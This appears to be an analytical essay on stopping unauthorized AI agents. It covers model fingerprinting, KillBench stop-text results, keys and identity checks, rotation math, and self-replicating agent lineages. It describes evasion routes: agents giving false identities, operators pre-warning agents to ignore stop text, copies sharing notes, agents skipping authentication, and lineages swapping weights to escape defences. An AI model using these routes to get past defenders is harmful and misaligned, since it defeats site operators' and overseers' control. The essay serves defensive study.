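*Say Shibboleth* builds its questions into fake services because an attacking agent has no reason to answer a questionnaire. To get what looks like a useful credential, the agent has to name its model and write a justification. Agents often gave false names at some point, but the first plausible name was correct in 84% to 90% of runs. Writing style alone identified the right model out of 15 in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% by chance. Combining the name with writing style raised accuracy to 90% to 92%.

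When the researchers told six models to hide their identity, the names the models gave became unreliable, but their writing style still helped identify them. The classifier's accuracy from style fell by only three or four points on harnesses it had not been trained on, which suggests that style comes mostly from the weights. Harnesses also differ in their behavior, such as how long they wait for a slow command. These differences were enough to identify which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, but switching to a new harness would change this behavior without changing the model.

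New weights would probably stop a model from matching its old profile, though no study has tested this as a way past a defence. It might work only briefly, since Parikh's method can add a new model by sampling its answers once. A retrained model may also keep many of its parent's answer patterns. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match in how they answer, though Parikh notes that this does not prove that one derives from the other.

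Identification is an imprecise barrier because it reveals the model but not who is using it. A service that blocked a popular model would also turn away that model's legitimate users.

### Text that makes an agent stop

Some defenders would like to stop unauthorized agents by putting text on a web page. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, KillBench, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* and later extended it to newer models. Agents received 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details from a website, and the second page they visited contained text meant to stop them.

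The main score leaves out agents that refused before reaching the text. If 40 of 100 agents refuse before reaching the text and 30 of the other 60 stop when they read it, the score is 30/60, or 50%. The table shows the average score for each kind of text and how often GPT-5.2 still completed harmless tasks when the same text was present.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
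|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Wording refined by trial and error against several models | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice citing computer misuse laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Machine-optimized string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

In the best case, with Grok-4.3 as the model, the refined wording stopped 98% of the remaining runs. Averaged over all four texts, though, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of runs and Gemma 4 in 9%. Texts that worked also stopped most legitimate agents, so a website could use them only on pages that no authorized agent needs. These rates are upper limits, because the researchers made sure that every agent received the text.

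Although the text acts on the model's trained responses, an agent could often ignore it without new weights if its operator had warned it in advance. With the warning, the score fell from 56.8% to 16.4% for the refined wording and from 62.9% to 7.7% for the direct command. Agents can therefore mostly adapt to this defence in context when their operators expect it.

The legal notice's effect seems to depend more on the weights. The notice stopped GPT-5.2 in 73% of runs, but it stopped a model whose safety training had been removed in only 0.16%. Lee and colleagues infer that the notice works only on models that have learned to respect the law. That is plausible, but they did not test the same model with its safety training intact, and Gemma 4, which has such training, stopped in only 3% of runs. The model without safety training still stopped in 36% to 39% of runs when it read the direct command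 or the refined wording, so removing the training did not remove every disposition to stop.

*Say Shibboleth* reports that planted instructions are unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 and reveal to the agent that the site is hostile. The unreliability may be a side effect of making agents safer for their users, because developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, including a defender's command to stop.

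Agents may keep other dispositions even after a warning in context. Roh and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized. It is unknown whether a better instruction would have changed their behaviour or whether that would have required new weights.

### Keys, identities and machines

A secret key is the clearest example of a barrier that an agent can't overcome by learning. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An agent that tried a billion billion values every second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. It can't improve with practice either, because each wrong guess rules out only one value. This assumes that the encryption has no flaw and that nobody has left the key where the agent can read it.

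However, if a key is stored in a file that is part of an agent's saved state, every copy that receives the file inherits the key and can use it. The defender then has to revoke the key or keep it in hardware that can use it without releasing it.

Identity checks tie access to a person or organization. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through legal entities, each presenting a credential signed with its private key. A bank could check the credential against a public registry. US rules already require banks to have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity.

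No one knows how well such checks would work against agents. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that existing identity systems were made for people and predictable machines, and that nobody can yet enforce an agent's identity at scale against cloning and impersonation.

Ordinary software also has to enforce the check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a test of mutual authentication between agents in which the agents occasionally agreed to skip it. The keys were sound, but a language model decided whether to ask for them, so text alone could persuade it not to.

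A large model needs a computer with enough memory, and learning cannot remove this physical limit. An agent might still gain access to such a computer, for example by paying for it or exploiting a weakness. The defender then has to ask the four questions again about the payment system or the weakness.

### How often a defender would have to change something

A defender who can't build a permanent barrier may still be able to change things faster than the agent recovers. Suppose that an agent needs L encounters with a system to recover from a change, and that the defender makes a new change every T encounters. The agent works normally for at most this share of the time:

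share = 1 − L/T, or 0 if T is smaller than L

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Without notes, the agent needs 30 encounters to recover. If the defender rotates among a few old arrangements, notes on each could cut this to five encounters, just enough to recognize which one is back. If each change brings a new arrangement, accurate notes on the old ones don't help, and misleading notes might raise the number to 45.

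| Agent's situation | L | Change every 300 | Every 60 | Every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 30 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Inherited notes, changes recur | 5 | 98% | 92% | 75% |
| Inherited notes, changes are new | 30 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Inherited notes that mislead | 45 | 85% | 25% | 0% |

A defender can alternate between two arrangements indefinitely against an agent without notes, but if the agent inherits notes, this works only until the notes cover both arrangements. If the defender switches every 20 encounters, the agent can't learn an arrangement the first time it appears, but it could finish learning it the second time if it saves its partial progress.

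Copies that share notes recover even faster. If ten copies could divide the 30 encounters perfectly, each would need only three. They would then work up to 85% of the time even if the defender made a new change every 20 encounters per copy. A defender therefore has to count encounters across the whole group, as with query limits.

Frequent changes also disrupt authorized people and agents. The defender can reduce this disruption by privately telling them about each change. Their L is then close to zero, while the unauthorized agent still has to work out what changed.

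### Newer models and older lineages

The strongest objection to treating new weights as a separate requirement is that each generation of models needs them less. Bingo puzzles stopped earlier agents but are now easy. A newer model may also notice unannounced changes sooner, which lowers L. In the illustration, a model that recovers in 10 encounters instead of 30 would work half the time even if the defence changed every 20 encounters. A list of defences that call for new weights could therefore be out of date within months.

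A new model does not improve an agent that keeps running on an old one. Qwen3.5-9B did not get better at CAPTCHAs when Ant Group released its trained version. A lineage, meaning an agent and the copies descended from it, has the same weaknesses as long as its weights stay the same. It has to obtain the newer model to benefit from progress elsewhere.

A lineage could in principle change its weights without any training by switching to a newer open model, much as the commercial models installed an open one in the self-replication tests. Its copies would then receive the new weights. However, inherited notes can suit a new model badly, as Goyal and Ray found, and the new model might refuse the task.

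The reply is therefore strongest for a lineage that can't get access to newer models. Access depends largely on barriers that learning can't overcome, such as the secrecy of the newest weights, identity checks on customers and control over powerful computers. The reply offers little reassurance to the operators of a public website, which has to withstand any model a visitor uses.
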